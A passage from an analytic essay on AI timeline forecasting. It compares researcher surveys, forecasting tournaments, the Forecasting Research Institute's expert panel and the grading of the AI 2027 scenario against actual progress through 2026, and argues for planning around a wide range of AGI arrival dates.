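A deeper objection is that AI researchers have no sound basis for such forecasts. Grace partly agrees. She lists inconsistency as one of the survey's main weaknesses, and says the answers vary so widely that most individuals must be far wrong, although the group as a whole might do better. She defends the survey on the grounds that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and the rough guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guess of one official. That is a reasonable case for running the survey, but it doesn't justify treating 2047 or 2116 as a measurement. The former AI Impacts employee reads "by 2116" as "maybe never", and is unsure whether the median researcher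 expects AGI in the foreseeable future, or at all.

### The 2054 forecast for a famous mathematical problem

Some of the 39 tasks are specific enough to check. One is to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In 2023 researchers thought AI would take 27 years to solve such a problem, longer than for any other task on the list.

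AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Todd reports that the median forecast for solving such a problem was now about 2054, slightly later than the year before, despite rapid progress in AI. In the month the results came out, AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, although formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

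A median of 2054 still leaves some chance of 2026. If the chance of the event each year, given that it hadn't already happened, were constant, an even chance over 30 years would imply about a 4% chance in the first 21 months. Most people expect that yearly chance to start low and rise, so the typical researcher probably gave less than 4%. Still, their median, which was 30 years away, now looks 28 years too late, and better-informed people weren't much closer. Todd, who follows AI closely and expected faster progress than most, had given only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make progress of this kind, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

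The surveys haven't always predicted dates that were too late. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had included since 2016, researchers in 2023 expected AI to achieve 15 later than the 2016 group had expected, which suggests that the first group was too optimistic about many of them. Also, a computer can check a mathematical proof, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence that AI can do the work of surgeons or managers.

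The researchers also got the order wrong. In 2023 they thought machines would outdo people at every task by 2047, three years before they expected AI to solve a problem like this one. (The two forecasts came mostly from different people, and such problems might have been beyond humans too.) They expected AI to be able to wire a new house ten years before it could solve a famous open problem, yet no robot on sale can do a typical worker's job. If experts can misjudge which tasks are hard as well as how long they will take, the jobs they expect to be automated last, including their own, may not be.

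## Forecasting tournaments and panels scored against events

Few of the dates in the researcher surveys have arrived, so the accuracy of most of those forecasts is still unknown. Forecasting tournaments also include questions about the next few years, and some of these now have answers. Informed people have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, above all in mathematics. They have been more accurate about its effects on the wider economy, which most expected to be small at this stage.

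### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's accuracy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead everyone to similar answers.

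*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

Participants made their last forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four concerned AI's performance on school competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU), questions about long texts (QuALITY), and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The table shows the chance each group gave to what happened.

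| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups had thought this unlikely, but the experts had rated it nearly four times as likely. The outcomes of the four questions probably share one cause, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models, so together they favour the experts by a factor of about two to four. Multiplying the experts' advantage across all four questions gives a factor of about 65, which would be right only if the outcomes were independent.

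The experts may also have been more hopeful about technology in their own fields. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

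Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters couldn't beat simply predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. These simple predictions did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the trend prediction.

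The institute had also hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust, but participants' accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views about risks by 2100. More questions can be scored in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, has said by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

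### The expert panel and its forecast for AGI

Since June 2025 the institute has also surveyed a standing panel, which it introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel includes more than 300 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

The April and May 2026 wave used the institute's demanding definition of AGI, a system that outperforms very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens at all, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

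Because the second answer assumes success, 2050 is not the year by which the median expert gives AGI an even chance. To find the plain chance by 2050, we have to multiply:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or about 40%.

The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% around 2057. These figures are rough because they combine the medians of two separate answers, and they may not match any single expert's view. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but with a median year of 2047, so on this question they were no longer more sceptical than the experts.

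Panelists also rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, for which the institute's examples are agriculture and the industrial revolution. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10, the highest. Together, these imply a 35% chance that AI will be transformative, in roughly Karnofsky's sense, by 2040.

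Oddly, this is higher than the 20% chance of AGI by 2039. AI could transform the world without meeting the institute's definition of AGI, and an average can be higher than a median if a few people give very high figures. But the difference may also come from the wording of the questions, like the gap between tasks and occupations in the AI Impacts surveys.

The panel's forecasts for METR's task time horizon look inconsistent too. When the survey opened on 20 April, AI could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. But the median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. Eight hours is only one and a quarter doublings from 3.4, so the forecasts imply that each doubling would then take two and a half years or more. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published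 a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. At one doubling every seven months from there, the horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027.

People with exponential growth bias would give answers like these. The experts may instead have had reasons to expect a slowdown, or may not have compared their two answers.

### The dispute over the panel's questions

In one of the panel's first questions, in 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each as the best match for reality at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

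Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Similarly, two experts could both answer 23% and hold very different views. One might be sure that progress won't be rapid, but think that 23% of the panel will call it rapid anyway. The other might think there is a 23% chance that progress will be so obviously rapid that the whole panel calls it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will.

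At least one superforecaster admitted that he had misread the question and given his own probability. The critics also thought the slow scenario was too ambitious. It included robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, so people who expected less progress had no option that fitted their view.

The institute corrected its report but defended the design. It wants to score its panelists, and anyone can count the panel's votes even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. This is a good reason to ask the question, but the institute could also have asked panelists for their own probabilities.

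The 2026 AGI question avoids the worst of the problem because respondents give a probability, but it is the probability that more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. Someone nearly certain of AGI by 2100 might answer 80% because they think experts will keep raising the standard, while others might expect the panel to declare AGI too early. The 40% figure for 2050 therefore only approximates the chance of AGI itself. The institute has also announced surveys only until 2028, so someone would have to reassemble a panel to resolve the question for most of its dates.

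### Todd's scoring of forecasts

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from several groups with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Todd had joined the institute's panel in August 2025, so he could score his own forecasts too.

Todd had predicted that AI would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. This was more optimistic than most forecasts, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, which was also well above average. AI had already scored 53% by the end of 2025.

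Todd gives two main reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, like a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

A score of 2% that doubles every six months reaches 32% in two years, while one that gains two points every six months reaches only 10%. (The doubling rule works only for low scores, since a score above 50% can't double.) People in Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiment underestimated this kind of growth, and so did Todd, even though he studies AI trends closely. He had corrected both errors by the end of 2025, and says his forecasts then became more accurate.

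Company leaders were the main group to overestimate the pace of AI progress, though Todd thinks only slightly. He suggests that things they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. This seems generous to some of them. In December 2024, Elon Musk called it increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. Forethought quotes a more cautious forecast from January 2025 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, so he may still be right.

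Forecasters who already expected fast progress predicted benchmark results well. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, 421 people predicted results for the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were almost as close on a set of machine learning research problems. They underestimated results on cybersecurity tasks (62%, against a result of 82%) and slightly overestimated them on software repairs (88%, against 81%).

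They were much less accurate about revenue and public opinion. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI estimates that even with the right one they would have predicted only about $19 billion. They overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when only about 0.6% did.

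An older analysis from Open Philanthropy found similarly mixed errors in a tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. The direction of forecasters' errors has therefore varied across aspects of AI, and they have gone from overestimating revenue to underestimating it.

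### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes events month by month and attaches numbers to many of them, so its writers can check how closely events match it. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated the pace of progress on each measure as a percentage of the pace the scenario predicted. In February they put the overall pace at about 65%. By July, with more data, the figure was about 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70 to 90%, depending on which measures are used and how they are combined.

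Results varied widely around the average. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. But on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, the scenario had AI improving from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the actual score reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. METR's 80% time horizon grew at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on whether one uses the original graph, which contained an error, or a corrected curve.

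A pace can also give a forecast. The scenario appeared in April 2025 and has AI reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027, 32 months later. At 65% of that speed it would take

32 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 49 months,

which leads to mid-2029. At 75% it would take about 43 months, until late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and so put the end point up to a year later, in mid-2030, in their February calculation.

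This method assumes that the rest of the scenario will unfold in the same order, but parts of it already haven't. In the scenario the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, but by August it had not done so. The group's biggest error was about how much the public would worry about AI. In February the group estimated that AI's speed-up of research was also behind schedule. In November, after METR studied Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Such a sudden change suggests that nobody had been measuring the speed-up well.

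The group is grading its own work and has to decide which predictions count and how to average them. But it wrote the predictions down in advance and published its spreadsheet, so others can check the result. A pace of 75% is also impressive for a scenario that many readers dismissed as science fiction and that its own writers considered faster than their median forecasts.

### From eighteen months to a century

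Recent underestimates of AI progress are a reason to expect AI sooner, but not to rule out long delays. Suppose someone gave equal chances to AGI by 2030, AGI between 2030 and 2060, and AGI later or never. If the results of the last 18 months were twice as likely in the first case as in either of the others, the chances should now be 50%, 25% and 25%. This is a large change, but there is still a 25% chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2060.

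The test results may have little to do with the longer forecast. Lifland and Ege Erdil have differed by decades on when AGI will arrive, partly because they disagree about how informative benchmarks are, rather than about how fast scores will rise. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to do every task by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than people who expected it later. Together with the tournament's finding about risks by 2100, this suggests that a good record over a year or two is a poor way to choose between long-range forecasters.

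Better forecasters won't necessarily solve this problem. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, but researchers still need to find out how quickly this success fades on other kinds of question. In 2022, superforecasters had the best records available, and they gave a 2.3% chance to an event that happened within three years.

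In early 2025 Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while. He and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effects on output or employment by late 2026. But this doesn't favour slow forecasts over fast ones, since many people who expect AGI soon also expected little change by now.

AI revenue shows that a quantity can grow fast and still be too small to show up in economic statistics. Superforecasters predicted that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion by July. That is about a tenth of one percent of world output, so it could triple twice and still be below one percent. The lack of a visible effect in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about 2036, although revenue growth will eventually slow, perhaps long before AI changes the economy much.

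### The case for a wide range of dates

Toby Ord argues in his Forethought essay that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. One of his reasons is that well-informed people disagree. Anyone confident in a narrow range of years has to believe that many equally informed people are very unlikely to be right. In the institute's first panel surveys, in 2025, the most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30% or less.

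Ord also points out that individual experts are less certain than their reputations suggest. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each gave a range of dates for AI that could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their ranges overlapped a lot, and Ord thinks averaging the three forecasts is a reasonable approach. For example, if three forecasters gave chances of 70%, 30% and 10% for AI of this kind by a certain year, the average would be about 37%.

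These forecast dates have shifted by years, which is another reason for caution. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* reports that the Metaculus community's estimate for the first truly general AI was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. The estimate moved 16 years closer in two years, so people who had prepared only for the late 2040s would have been badly misled. Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved in both directions. His median for AI that could replace nearly all remote workers was once 2027. By early 2026 his median for a similar level of AI was 2030, and in November he moved his forecasts earlier again.

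Disagreement doesn't make every view equally credible. If sceptical forecasters keep underestimating AI, we should give their forecasts less weight instead of averaging everyone's equally. Ord also wrote before METR's study of Anthropic. But the range of forecast dates can move earlier and still be wide. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, but still a 20% chance that it would take until after January 2035.

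A wide range also doesn't entitle people to pick whichever date they like. Ord compares a government that does so to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* likewise recommends using forecasts to prepare for several possible futures, partly because nobody knows how reliable the methods are when so few long-range AI forecasts have reached their target dates.

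Planning for a wide range of arrival dates includes planning for AI to arrive late. Ord once thought there might not be time to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have much effect. He now puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book would have about a four in five chance of coming out in time to matter.
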